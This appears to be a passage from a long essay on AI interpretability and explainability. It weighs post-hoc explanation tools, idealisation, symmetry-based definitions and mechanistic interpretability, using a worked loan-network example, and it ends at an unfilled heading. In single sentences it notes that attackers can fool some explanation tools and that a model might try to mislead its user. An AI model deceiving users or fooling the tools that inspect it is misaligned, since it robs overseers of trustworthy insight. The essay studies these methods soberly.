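Suppose a broker's clients all have debts of about 30, and the broker concludes that the bank wants an income of at least 40. This rule predicts the bank's decisions correctly until a client arrives with an income of 35 and a debt of 20. The broker expects a refusal, but the bank approves the loan because the client's income exceeds the debt by 15. Nothing in the broker's experience had suggested that the rule was wrong. Páez adds that functional understanding is a poor basis for assigning responsibility. If a model harms someone, a court cannot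 learn what went wrong from the model's past accuracy.

Páez goes further and denies that trying out inputs can support real counterfactual reasoning, since it yields only generalisations from a few cases. This seems too strong. The loan network has only two inputs, so a broker who varied debts as well as incomes would soon find the right rule. Páez's warning is much more convincing for a network that takes photographs as input, because nobody could try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

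### Understanding without an explanation

Páez also thinks that people can understand something without having an explanation of it, and borrows an example from the philosopher of science Peter Lipton. Planets sometimes appear to reverse direction when seen from Earth. Someone who watches an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, may see why this happens without being able to put it into words. Similarly, a subway map helps travellers understand the system better than an accurate plan of the tunnels would, even though the map's distances are wrong.

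Páez would like AI researchers to use such devices without calling them explanations, because the word means nothing if it covers everything that helps. Strevens takes the opposite view, that understanding why something occurs means grasping a correct explanation of it. Fleisher says only that grasping an explanation is enough for understanding and leaves open whether it is necessary.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as an explanation, because Strevens could say that the person watching the orrery has grasped one without putting it into words. But it could matter to a bank if a rule required it to state its reasons for refusing an applicant. If the bank's website let her move sliders for income and debt and watch the decision change, she might come to understand her refusal very well, but the bank would still not have stated its reasons.

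### Rudin's objection

Knowledge is factive, meaning that nobody can know something false. Duncan Pritchard argues that understanding why something happened is factive too. If someone believes that arson destroyed her house when the cause was faulty wiring, she does not understand why it burned down. Páez replies with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to explain the collapse of a bridge. Strictly speaking, the theory is false, but we would hardly say that the engineer cannot understand the collapse.

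Catherine Elgin goes further and argues that even a central claim can be false. Copernicus was wrong that the Earth's orbit is a circle, but his theory was still an advance in understanding over the one it replaced. Jonathan Kvanvig takes a middle position and allows false beliefs at the edges of a subject but not at its centre. His position fits many cases, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it needs an account of what makes a belief central.

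The question matters for AI because many post-hoc tools, such as LIME, misdescribe the network by design. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black boxes in this way and use models they can follow directly. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) summarises the objection that such explanations only approximate what a model does and give no access to how it works. Babic and colleagues made a similar complaint about medical AI in 2021 and called the result "ersatz understanding".

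Fleisher restates the objection as an argument with three premises: the explanation computes something different from the model, its outputs sometimes differ from the model's, and an explanation with both faults probably does not provide much understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises. If a simple explanation matched a complex network on every input, the network's owner could use the explanation instead of the network. In the unusual case of the loan network, the three-branch rule does match exactly, so the bank could use only the rule.

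The broker's rule shows how a departure from the model can do harm. Among customers with debts close to 30, "Income must be at least 40" agrees with almost every decision. But it gives the wrong reason, so a refused applicant who earns 35 and owes 28 would conclude that she needs a better-paid job, when she only has to pay off 3 of her debt.

### Fleisher's reply from idealisation

Fleisher rejects the third premise because scientists learn a great deal from models they know are false. The textbook case is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. The law describes molecules that take up no space and do not attract one another, though no such molecules exist.

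The van der Waals equation corrects for both assumptions, so we can use it to check where the ideal gas law works. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a volume of 24.6 litres, both equations give a pressure of about 1 atmosphere. If we squeeze the gas into half a litre, the ideal gas law gives about 49 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation about 39.

Fleisher describes three benefits of such deliberate falsehoods, or idealisations. They make a model simple enough to follow. They can also show which factors do not matter. The gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero, from which a competent reader can infer that attraction makes no important difference under ordinary conditions. Finally, they can remove things that do matter, so that one pattern stands out. To explain why vampire bats share food with hungry neighbours, biologists have used a model with an infinite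 population that reproduces without sex, which isolates the long-term advantage of returning favours.

Fleisher claims that LIME offers the same benefits. LIME builds its simple local model by making many altered copies of an input, running the network on each one, and fitting a linear model to the results, with the most weight given to the copies closest to the original. In one well-known case, it revealed that a network trained to tell wolves from huskies was relying on the snow in the background. The linear model's internal structure was very different from the network's, but it was accurate enough to expose the mistake.

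To explain the loan network's score for the applicant with a surplus of 7, LIME would give income a weight of 1 and debt a weight of −1, which is exactly right for small changes. For the applicant who earns 90 and owes 20, it would give both a weight of zero, which is also right for small changes, since her score stays at 10. But if she concluded that her debt does not matter and borrowed another 65, the bank would refuse her.

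### When the reply works

The last example suggests one condition, that the reader knows the account is an idealisation and over what range it holds. Scientists can use the gas law without believing anything false, because they accept it as a convenient fiction. A scientist who took it as literal fact would have a defective understanding of gases. Páez likewise requires that the limits of simplified models of a network be made clear. Physicists know the limits of the gas law well, but a customer who receives a bar chart of important factors may not even know that it is an approximation.

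The account also has to be right about what the reader is asking. Leaving out unit two is harmless when the reader asks why the bank refused someone, because unit two never changes a decision, but it is a serious error when the reader asks why nobody scores above 10.

Somebody also has to check the account against the network. Consider an applicant whose surplus is exactly 10. Earning more adds nothing to her score, while each unit of income she loses lowers it by one point, and any loss means she is refused the loan. If LIME raised and lowered her income and debt equally often, it would give income a weight of one half, which averages the two effects on her score and describes neither. This is a distortion rather than an idealisation, though a bar chart of the weights would not reveal it.

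Fleisher answers such doubts by saying we should judge explanation tools as we judge scientific models, by their evidence and predictions. That is reasonable, and a network is easier to test than a colony of bats because its owner can run it as often as they like. The applicant cannot do this, so she depends on someone else's checks.

Many current tools do badly on such checks. Fleisher acknowledges that different tools often rank different features as most important for the same decision, and that attackers can fool some of them. Oh cites a 2024 result by Bilodeau and colleagues that widely used methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a network behaves. Fleisher's argument therefore shows that false explanations can give understanding, but not that the ones people receive usually do.

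The reply is weakest where an institution owes someone a justification. Fleisher holds that a bank may simplify how the network calculated an applicant's score, but if it tells her that her income was too low, that must be the actual reason for the decision. On this point Fleisher and Rudin are closer than their dispute suggests.

### Oh's defence for science

Nick Oh defends post-hoc explanations for a narrower purpose, scientific discovery. Oh proposes a standard of "bounded factivity", meaning truth within limits that the researcher states. A simplified account of a network can then suggest a hypothesis, which researchers can test on the world.

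Oh's example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks on images of pancreas tissue and used several tools to see what the networks relied on. Researchers had concentrated on beta cells, which produce insulin, but the best network relied more on other cells and on nerve structures. The tools also highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters where insulin-producing cells sit. Klein and colleagues measured the distances and found that islets in patients with diabetes were significantly closer to fat cells, after allowing for age, sex and body mass. This finding rests on the measurements, so a misleading explanation of the network would have wasted the researchers' time without making the result false.

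Oh also argues that a model simple enough to follow is a simplification of the world, so anyone who accepts such models should accept simplified explanations of opaque ones. Oh overlooks a difference that matters outside science. If a bank uses a simple rule to decide on loans, the rule may be wrong about who will repay, but it is still a true account of why the bank refused someone, whereas an approximation of an opaque model may be wrong about both. Oh also admits that the case for bounded factivity rests mainly on one study and does not yet include a way to measure whether the bounds are tight enough.

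### A clear model with a weak link to the world

Another philosopher, Emily Sullivan, uses the term "link uncertainty" for a different obstacle, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is supposed to represent. This obstacle remains even if a scientist understands the model completely. Oh illustrates it with Sullivan's example, Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which shows how neighbourhoods could become segregated through residents' individual preferences. The model's rules are simple enough for anyone to follow, but it explains the segregation of a real city only if there is evidence that these preferences caused it.

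Sullivan, by contrast, argues that scientists may learn about the world from an opaque model without knowing much about its inner workings, if there is strong evidence linking the model to the world. This conflicts with the common assumption that opacity stops scientists from learning from neural networks.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, build on Sullivan's work and narrow what Oh's earlier defence can establish. They argue that even a model that predicts perfectly, together with a perfectly accurate explanation of it, is not enough to show how a phenomenon works. Testing the predictions compares the model's outputs with the outcomes, and testing the explanation compares it with the model. Neither test checks whether the model reaches its outputs in the way the phenomenon produces its outcomes.

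One of their cases comes from DeGrave and colleagues, who trained networks in 2021 to detect covid-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on test images from the same sources, but explanation tools showed that they were relying partly on the edges of the images and on the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The researchers confirmed the explanations by swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image, which changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The markers predicted the disease only because the positive and negative images came from different places, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

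More testing exposed that problem, but it might not expose every problem of this kind. Suppose that at every hospital where anyone can test, sick patients always lie on the table differently from healthy ones. A network that detects posture would then make the same predictions as one that detects disease. To tell which network they had, researchers would need to deliberately look for patients whose posture doesn't depend on their health, for example in a ward that images everyone in the same position.

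The loan network can mislead a researcher in the same way. Suppose it predicts accurately who will repay, and an economist who understands every step of it concludes that a large surplus causes people to repay. The real cause might be secure employment, which also tends to produce a large surplus. The economist could test this by giving some borrowers extra money, leaving their jobs unchanged, and seeing whether more of them repay, but could not find out by studying the network more closely.

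## The view that interpretability is a testable property

Fleisher defines a model as interpretable to a person if that person can understand it well enough. This definition does not specify what a bank should measure to find out whether its network is interpretable. Many computer scientists want a definition they can test models against, so that a claim that a model is interpretable can turn out to be false.

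### Models built to be easy to follow

The usual approach is to restrict what kind of model the training program may produce. Some engineers allow only a short list of if-then rules or a decision tree with few questions. Others use a sparse linear score, which adds up a handful of weighted inputs and ignores the rest. The lasso, a standard method for finding such scores, penalises large weights during training, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. Rudin recommends these kinds of models for high-stakes decisions.

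*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tests ordinary decision trees with capped depth; GOSDT, which searches for a provably minimal tree; and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. All three restrict the model with the aim of simulatability, meaning that a person can inspect the whole model and calculate its output.

### Simulatability as a test

The first serious candidate for a criterion was simulatability, which requires that a person be able to work through a model's calculation in "reasonable" time. Lipton admits that what counts as reasonable is subjective, but argues that human limits leave a range of only several orders of magnitude. This excludes a network with millions of weights. But even a thousandfold range could run from one minute to nearly 17 hours, and many models would take a person some time within that range.

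It is also unclear whether to count everything in the model or only the steps behind one output. Suppose every path through a decision tree has 20 yes-or-no questions. The tree contains more than a million questions, yet anyone can follow a single case through it in 20 steps. Lipton therefore suggests two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and one on the work needed for a single output. A refused applicant needs to see only her own path, while a regulator looking for discrimination might have to inspect the whole tree.

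Researchers have no set protocol for measuring simulatability, according to *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020). One earlier study measured how far people's estimates of a linear model's output were from the real output. The 2020 study instead counted people's correct answers to multiple-choice questions about formulas. The two methods can give different results, since someone who always guesses 9 when the answer is 10 does well on the first but may fail the second.

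People can also simulate a model correctly and still misread it. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may have a positive or negative weight on vaccination, depending on whether it also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. A person could work through both versions without a mistake and draw opposite conclusions about vaccines from them.

### A definition by symmetries

In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (January 2026), Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that existing definitions are not "actionable", meaning that nobody can derive from them how to build an interpretable model. They propose defining interpretability by symmetries. A symmetry is a change that leaves something the same, as turning a circle leaves its shape the same. The mathematician Felix Klein used symmetries to organise geometry in the nineteenth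 century, and physicists later built theories around them.

They hypothesize that four such conditions together identify the models that are interpretable for a given user. They state the conditions in category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the maps between them, but each can also be stated in plain language.

### Inference equivariance

This condition makes simulatability exact. Let f be the model, g the user's mental model (the rule she carries in her head), and t a translation from the model's terms into hers. The condition is that, for every input x,

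t(f(x)) = g(t(x))

In words, running the model and translating its output must give the same result as translating the input and applying the user's own rule.

A user of the loan network might have the mental model "Income must exceed debt by at least 10". She can predict decisions directly from this rule. To predict scores, she has to extend it, and the natural extension is that the score equals the surplus.

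| Income | Debt | Network's decision | Her prediction | Network's score | Her prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 35 | refusal | refusal | 7 | 7 |
| 42 | 32 | approval | approval | 10 | 10 |
| 90 | 20 | approval | approval | 10 | 70 |
| 30 | 40 | refusal | refusal | 0 | −10 |

She predicts every decision correctly, but she predicts the wrong score whenever the surplus is above 10 or below 0. So the network meets the condition for her only if its output is taken to be the decision rather than the score. A user who knows the three-branch rule predicts both the decision and the score correctly. Whether the loan network is interpretable therefore depends on both the user and the choice of output.

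The condition covers every input, so checking inputs one at a time takes a lot of computation. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such images, or about 10³⁰, and a computer checking a billion a second would need some 40 trillion years. They overstate the number of evaluations when they say it exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at around 10⁸⁰. The loan network avoids the problem because a few lines of algebra cover all applicants at once. Such proofs depend on the model having a convenient structure, and the remaining conditions are partly meant to provide one.

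Barbiero and colleagues also say that being able to predict a model's outputs is "essential (but not enough)". Our user, for example, predicts every decision without knowing about unit two.

### Information invariance

An interpretable model should keep only the information that its task needs. More exactly, there must be a summary of the inputs that varies much less than the inputs do but is just as useful for predicting the output. If MI stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, the condition is

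MI(output; inputs) = MI(output; summary)

For the loan network, the surplus is such a summary. If income and debt can each be any whole number from 0 to 100, there are 10,201 possible applications but only 201 possible surpluses. The score depends only on the surplus, so a user who wants to check her predictions has just 201 cases to try.

Barbiero and colleagues say that sparse decision trees and deep neural networks can both meet this condition, since a network's layers may compress the input. So the condition does little by itself to show which models people can follow.

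### Concept-closure invariance

The translation t must also preserve meaning. Barbiero and colleagues treat a concept as a set of objects paired with all the descriptions those objects share, where no other object fits every one of those descriptions. A translation is sound if the translated description fits the same objects as the original. For example, "black" can be soundly translated into French as *noir* but not as *un*.

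Suppose an engineer translates "unit one is above zero" as "the applicant has an income". The applicant who earns 30 and owes 40 has an income, but her unit one is 0, so the translation is wrong for her. "Income exceeds debt" is a sound translation because it is true of exactly the applicants whose unit one is above zero.

Some models meet the condition by design. A concept bottleneck model first scores features that people have named, then computes its output from those scores alone.

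### Structural invariance

The last condition is that the model's calculation must belong to a class that the user can reason about. One of the paper's examples is a model whose output is likely when exactly one of two inputs is on. A student who thinks only in weighted sums cannot represent this model, because in a weighted sum, if switching on either input raises the output, switching on both raises it further. This model's output instead falls back when both are on. A researcher whose mental models allow a change of slope can represent it, so the model is interpretable for the researcher but not for the student.

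The class of interpretable models may also depend on the field. In medical risk scoring, doctors may need a model to be monotonic, meaning that a worse test result never lowers the predicted risk. On this definition, an unrestricted neural network is not interpretable in that field, even if it is accurate.

A model can belong to the right class and still be too large for the user to work out, as a weighted sum of ten thousand inputs would be for the student. The definition can exclude such a model if it also limits the size of models in the student's class, but somebody has to choose the limit, which brings back Lipton's problem with "reasonable".

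### What the definition rules out

Several popular methods fail at least one condition:

| Condition | What fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Information invariance | Tools that score each input's importance, such as LIME and SHAP | They work on the original inputs and do not guarantee a smaller summary |
| Concept-closure invariance | Decision trees and additive models applied to pixels | Single pixels do not match human concepts |
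| Structural invariance | Sparse autoencoders, and concept-based models that pass their concepts to an unrestricted network | The calculation has no defined form for a user to reason with |

An additive model applies a separate function to each input and sums the results. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to re-express another network's activity as a small number of active features.

Excluding trees on pixels seems right, and it corrects the habit of calling every small tree interpretable. Excluding LIME is less informative. For the applicant with a surplus of 7, LIME's weights of 1 and −1 do show that only the difference between income and debt matters. LIME is excluded because it doesn't guarantee this, but we can't infer from that how often it misleads people.

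*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection to the whole framework, which specifies what ought to stay the same but leaves unclear what goes wrong in practice when a method violates a condition. The paper also warns of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers look only for structure that fits existing human concepts and miss other structure that affects the model's behaviour. It cites work by Schut and colleagues, in which concepts extracted from a chess program helped grandmasters improve, as evidence that unfamiliar structure can be worth finding. Under a definition of interpretability tied to the players' existing vocabulary, those concepts would have made the program count as less interpretable.

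Barbiero and colleagues also assume that the user's class of mental models is "given", and their definition includes no procedure for identifying it. Suppose an applicant thinks about debt only as a share of income. The bank approves someone who earns 42 and owes 32 (76 per cent) but refuses someone who earns 20 and owes 15 (75 per cent). No limit on the share fits both decisions, so the network is not interpretable for her. Yet she could probably learn within a minute to think in terms of income minus debt. Whether the network then becomes interpretable, or was interpretable all along, depends on which mental models we count as hers.

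### The Standard Interpretable Model

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), a larger paper with several of the same authors, turns the definition into a procedure. Designers start from premises about what a particular user needs and derive symmetries from them. They then turn each symmetry into a constraint, a quantity that equals zero when the symmetry holds and otherwise measures how badly the model violates it.

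The paper works this out for a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, and arrives at three symmetries instead of four:

- The model's concepts must change in the same direction as the user's. If she judges that an apple has become larger, the model's score for size must rise.
- The output must not change unless some shared concept changes.
- The model must combine concepts in a way that the user can handle. A rule with a thousand conditions may be perfectly clear in each part, but nobody can use it.

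Simulatability no longer has a condition of its own and is instead part of the requirement on how concepts combine.

We can calculate all three for the loan network. We start with direction and let unit one stand for the surplus. When a surplus rises from −10 to −5, unit one stays at 0, so it fails on direction. The bank can fix this by using the unit's sum before negative values become 0.

To test whether the output depends only on shared concepts, the paper compares how the output and those concepts respond to small changes in the inputs. For the applicant with a surplus of 7, one more unit of income raises the score by 1 and one more unit of debt lowers it by 1, which gives the direction (1, −1). The surplus has the same direction, so the violation is 0. If "income" were the only shared concept, its direction would be (1, 0). That covers half of the squared length of (1, −1), and the violation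 would be the remaining half.

To test how concepts combine, suppose the user can handle only straight lines. On a straight line, the value at any point equals the average of the values at equal distances on either side. The network's score is 10 at a surplus of 10, but its scores at surpluses of 5 and 15 are 5 and 10, which average 7.5. The score therefore fails the test for this user.

Engineers can add the constraints as penalties during training, which encourages a model to satisfy them but doesn't guarantee that it will on new inputs. They can also build the constraints into the architecture, so that the model satisfies them on every input.

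The researchers also applied the constraints to existing models. In one test, they made copies of an image of a handwritten digit, each redder than the last, and asked three vision-language models which image in each pair was redder. All three made many mistakes, and two sometimes changed their answer when the researchers swapped the images. For one of these two, Moondream2, the researchers instead matched each image to the nearest of a series of reference images sorted by redness. This gave a perfect ranking, which showed that the model contained information about redness that its answers did not reflect.

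Another test examined chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. For the older model Qwen2.5, the violation was above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the reasoning accounted for little of what drove the prediction. For Steerling-8B, a language model built around concepts, about 500 of its roughly 33,000 human-supervised concepts were enough to bring the violation below 0.1. But 500 concepts are still too many for a person to inspect, and keeping only 16 made the model's predictions worse.

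The paper's comparison of methods is stricter than the January one. It credits logistic regression, decision trees, LIME and SHAP with none of the three symmetries, because they assume that their inputs already match the user's concepts. That assumption is often true for loan applications, with columns for income and debt. A short linear score could then be easy to follow even though the method that produced it doesn't guarantee this.

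### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

A model that may use only shared concepts cannot use anything those concepts leave out. *The Standard Interpretable Model* proposes to recover the loss by adding a residual, a second component that can use the whole input:

output = interpretable part + residual

Two rules keep the residual from overriding the interpretable part. First, the interpretable part must learn exactly what it would have learned if trained alone, so that engineers can recover it later by switching off the residual. Second, changing a concept should shift the full output by the same amount as it shifts the interpretable part's output.

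The researchers tested this by training small language models on simple stories, using 623 concepts. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model with concepts alone had a perplexity more than ten times that of an ordinary model of similar size. Adding a residual closed most of the gap, and the design that followed both rules did best. Changing a concept in that design also affected the output about twice as much as in a design with an unrestricted residual.

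The paper concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design", but its experiment supports a narrower claim. When the researchers switched off the residual, perplexity rose back to about the level of the model with concepts alone. When the residual is on, the output can change while every shared concept stays the same, which violates the second symmetry. Suppose the bank adds a residual that reads an applicant's full banking history. Her surplus would count as before, and the bank could show her that part of the score. But the residual could still turn an approval into a refusal, and she could not find the reason in the concepts. The design is useful for seeing how much of an accurate model people can follow, but it does not make the rest easier to follow.

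### Murphy's denial

Barbiero and colleagues cite Kevin Murphy's textbook *Probabilistic Machine Learning: Advanced Topics* (2023) for the view that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will. They explain this view by saying that interpretability depends on the user and the task. They reply that three of their four conditions already refer to a user, and that the conditions stay the same when the user changes.

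This is a good reply to the argument from users. A holiday is affordable for someone if it costs no more than they can spend, and the same definition covers everybody, although budgets differ. But people can look up their budgets, while nobody has a comparable record of a borrower's mental models. *The Standard Interpretable Model* accepts that whether a model satisfies a given set of constraints can be settled mathematically, without a user study, while the choice of premises depends on people. A bank could therefore prove that its network is interpretable for a user who reasons in straight lines with two bends, without knowing whether any of its customers reasons that way.

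The claim to be universal is harder to defend. Barbiero and colleagues respond to the objection that four symmetries may not be enough by saying that researchers can add to the list or refine it. The later paper has three symmetries and lists as an open question whether they cover everything interpretability involves. If the list can change whenever someone finds a missing property, no missing property can refute the approach. Murphy's "never" is also unproven, since the failure of past definitions does not rule out a future one that works.

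Evidence could still count against a particular list of conditions. A model might satisfy every condition for a user who cannot follow it, or fail a condition even though people follow it without trouble. Finding either case would take experiments on people, whereas the tests of redness, chain-of-thought and perplexity measured only the models.

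## The view that explanations are found inside the network

A customer can predict every decision the loan network makes without knowing that it has a second unit. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability would say that she knows what the network does but not how, and they think an explanation should cover both.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set out the philosophy behind this view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They claim that a trained network already contains explanations of its behaviour, in the steps that turn its inputs into outputs. Nobody wrote these explanations, but researchers can try to extract them instead of inventing an account that happens to fit the outputs.

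### Why there might be something to extract

When an AI model recommends a stock, Ayonrinde and Jaburi want to know what about the business led to the recommendation, especially if the model might be trying to mislead the user. On the view they reject, a network picks up regularities from examples and makes predictions, and people can judge it only by its record, as they would an oracle. The user could then ask only how often the model has been right before.

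Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument that a network contains such explanations starts from compression. A pendulum's recorded positions could fill a book, but an equation and the starting conditions are enough to reproduce them, because the motion follows a pattern. A network that does well on new examples must also have learned patterns, since it cannot have memorised examples that were not in its training data. Training builds these patterns into the network as internal structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal account of a network's behaviour in terms of that structure an "ur-explanation".

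People who hold this view admit that some of what researchers find will be dull, such as memorised answers or unreliable rules of thumb. They also accept that a full trace of the calculation for one input, like the clerk's arithmetic, is a kind of explanation, but they don't think it is usually a good one, because it is neither short nor illuminating.

An ur-explanation describes calculations over representations, so giving one requires a test for when activity in a network represents something. The test used here comes from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding and has three conditions. The activity must carry information about the thing, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to make the network misrepresent the thing by artificially producing the activity for an input that wouldn't normally cause it. Unit one of the loan network meets all three conditions for the applicant's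 surplus. Its value rises with any positive surplus, the bank's decisions change if an engineer removes it, and writing a 10 into it makes the network approve an applicant whose surplus is only 7. Unit two is less clear because it lowers scores but never changes a decision, so whether the network "uses" it depends on whether we count the score or the decision as the output.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the claim that ur-explanations are real with the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. According to this argument, scientific theories predict so well that it would be a miracle if they were far from the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply it both to networks, whose success suggests that their representations correspond to things in the world, and to researchers' accounts of networks. If an account predicts the activity in every layer, and that activity passes Harding's tests,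 the account is probably close to the ur-explanation.

The second use is more convincing than the first. The networks that detected covid-19 partly from markers on X-rays did well on familiar test images without either a miracle or tracking the disease. Researchers studying a network can rule out such coincidences more easily because they can change any part of it and observe the effect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that each ur-explanation is unique, but this does not follow. An account's success may show that it is close to the truth, but a different account could be equally close.

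### Matching the outputs and matching the steps

Mechanistic faithfulness, unlike behavioural faithfulness, requires an account to match the model's steps as well as its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it "explanatory faithfulness" and define it using the values the model computes on the way to its output. At each layer *i*, the model's activity is xᵢ and the account implies a value sᵢ. The account is faithful to the extent that sᵢ is close to xᵢ at every layer, for a stated range of inputs.

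For an applicant who earns 90 and owes 20, different accounts of the loan network provide these values:

| Account | Decision | Score | Unit one | Unit two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | approval | 10 | 70 | 60 |
| "Income must exceed debt by at least 10" | approval | none | none | none |
| The three-branch rule (0, the surplus, or 10) | approval | 10 | none | none |
| "Take any positive surplus, then subtract whatever part of it exceeds 10" | approval | 10 | 70 | 60 |

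All the accounts give the same decision, but their differences matter when somebody changes the system. Suppose the bank raises its approval mark from 10 to 12. A manager who knows only the first rule will expect the bank to approve anyone with a surplus of at least 12. The bank will instead refuse everybody, because no score can exceed 10. The three-branch rule is enough to predict this. But if an engineer deletes unit two to save computing time, only the last account can be used to predict that this applicant's score will rise to 70.

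A complete list of a network's weights is perfectly mechanistically faithful, but it is not a useful explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also want explanations to be compact and to use concepts that people can grasp. This may not always be possible, because a network might rely on "alien concepts", their term for concepts that matter to its calculations but that no human could understand. They conjecture that most of the important behaviour of such systems is humanly understandable, and call this the weak principle of explanatory optimism (the strong version replaces "most" with "everything"). They offer no argument for either version, and say that a good argument against the weak one should make researchers in the field reconsider what they are doing.

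### Four marks of a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use four marks to separate mechanistic interpretability from other research on explaining AI.

A mechanistic explanation is **model-level**: it explains the network rather than the larger system around it. A language model only assigns probabilities to possible next words or word fragments. The product that people use adds a method of choosing one, and often tools such as web search. Reading the reasoning that a chatbot writes before its answer therefore counts as studying the system.

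The explanation is **ontic**, meaning that it refers only to things that really exist. The claim that the aether pushed a bottle, which knocked a pen off a desk, lists causes in order but fails this test because there is no aether. The test also excludes explanations that use convenient fictions, including the idealisations that Fleisher defends.

The explanation is **causal-mechanistic**, meaning that it follows the process step by step from cause to effect without gaps. For example, heating a metal rod makes its atoms vibrate faster, which increases the average distance between them, so the rod expands. Citing a correlation, a purpose or a general law, such as the law that metals expand when heated, does not count as an explanation in this sense. Neither does "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms", which refers to real things but describes no process.

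The last mark is that the explanation is **falsifiable**. They do not define the word, but philosophers since Karl Popper have used it for claims that some possible observation would refute. "Unit two removes the part of the surplus above 10" is falsifiable, because anyone with access can switch the unit off and check the scores. "Unit two helps the network work well" is too vague for any result to count clearly against it.

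The marks define a field and are not meant to rank it above others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the restriction to models is a historical accident, and they acknowledge its drawback, since the systems people deal with are more than models. If the bank let a manager overrule the loan network, even a perfect account of the network would leave some refusals unexplained.

### From single outputs to the whole system

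The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) reach a similar view in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* by asking what society needs from explanations. They describe most research on explainable AI as "divide and conquer", in which researchers choose a particular user and situation and look for a tool that suits them. The resulting explanations can serve a refused applicant well, but they argue that a collection of them does not show how the system works as a whole, so nobody can use it to predict what the system will do in unfamiliar conditions.

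Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. Researchers found that when they stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness. A tool that highlights the label correctly identifies the important part of the picture, but doesn't explain why the label outweighed the apple. When Goh and colleagues examined the network, they found units that respond both to images of a thing and to text about it, which makes the mistake easy to predict. Kästner and Crook ask what could happen if an airport used a model with a similar weakness to scan for weapons.

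Proponents of this view recommend studying networks as biologists study organisms, by breaking a behaviour into smaller functions, locating the parts responsible and testing them. Chris Olah and colleagues did this with InceptionV1, an image classifier. They generated images that strongly activated particular units, used these to sort the units into families, and found one family that seemed to detect curves. They then traced its connections back to the input, through five layers and about 50,000 parameters. They used artificial images to help rule out that the units recognised only certain curved objects. Finally, they set the weights of a new network by hand to match their account of the circuit, and it responded much as the original did.

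That last test is impressive because the copy would probably have failed if the account had been wrong. But the study explains only how the early layers of one network detect curves, not how a whole system works. Kästner and Crook respond to doubts about scale by arguing that the same patterns recur within a network, so nobody has to examine each of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. They are also more confident than Ayonrinde and Jaburi about alien concepts, because scientists have often had to invent concepts for unfamiliar things. Both replies are reasons to try, but Kästner and Crook accept that how far a given network can be broken down is an empirical question.

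### Defining an interpretation by how its parts compose

Accurate descriptions of many parts may still not add up to an explanation. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, May 2026) proposed a definition that requires them to add up. The paper, which Ayonrinde co-wrote, modifies the earlier definition of faithfulness because a network's layers may not be its natural parts. In the version of the loan network with a thousand copies of unit one, an explanation that strictly matches the layer needs a thousand entries for one job.

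The proposal separates a model's wiring, which shows its parts and how they connect, from the function that each part computes. An interpretation must describe every part it covers in a way that fits both. In symbols,

I_S = I_C ∘ ⟦·⟧

where ⟦·⟧ takes each part to its function, I_C describes functions in human terms, and I_S describes parts. Describing a part directly must give the same result as working out its function and describing that. If an engineer labels unit two "savings", the label fails, because the unit computes max(0, I − D − 10), which is not a measure of savings.

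This condition alone is too easy to meet, since the description "a mathematical function" is true of every part. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require that someone could rebuild each part's function from its description, within a tolerance the user chooses. "The surplus, or zero if there is none" is enough to rebuild unit one, but "something about the applicant's finances" is not. A reader who can rebuild every part and knows how the parts are connected can also work out what the whole network does.

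Many interpretations may pass, and the paper recommends the one with the shortest description. Its measure combines the length needed to describe the wiring and functions with the difficulty of putting those functions into human terms. Merging the thousand copies back into one unit reduces the length and changes no scores. Other ways of shortening a model might leave it with fewer parts that are harder to explain. Under the paper's "parsimony criterion", rewriting a model improves its explanation only if the reduction in length is at least as large as any increase in difficulty.

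Researchers can calculate the first quantity, but the second depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues suggest measuring length with a code that gives shorter descriptions to the kinds of parts people find easier to understand. If the code ranks models correctly, shortening the description never makes the explanation worse. But researchers must first find out what people find easy to understand, and Barbiero and colleagues' definition lacks the same information. Gauderis and colleagues argue that their principles lead to counterparts of those four symmetries, except that models fall on a scale instead of passing or failing.

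### How Claude adds 36 and 59

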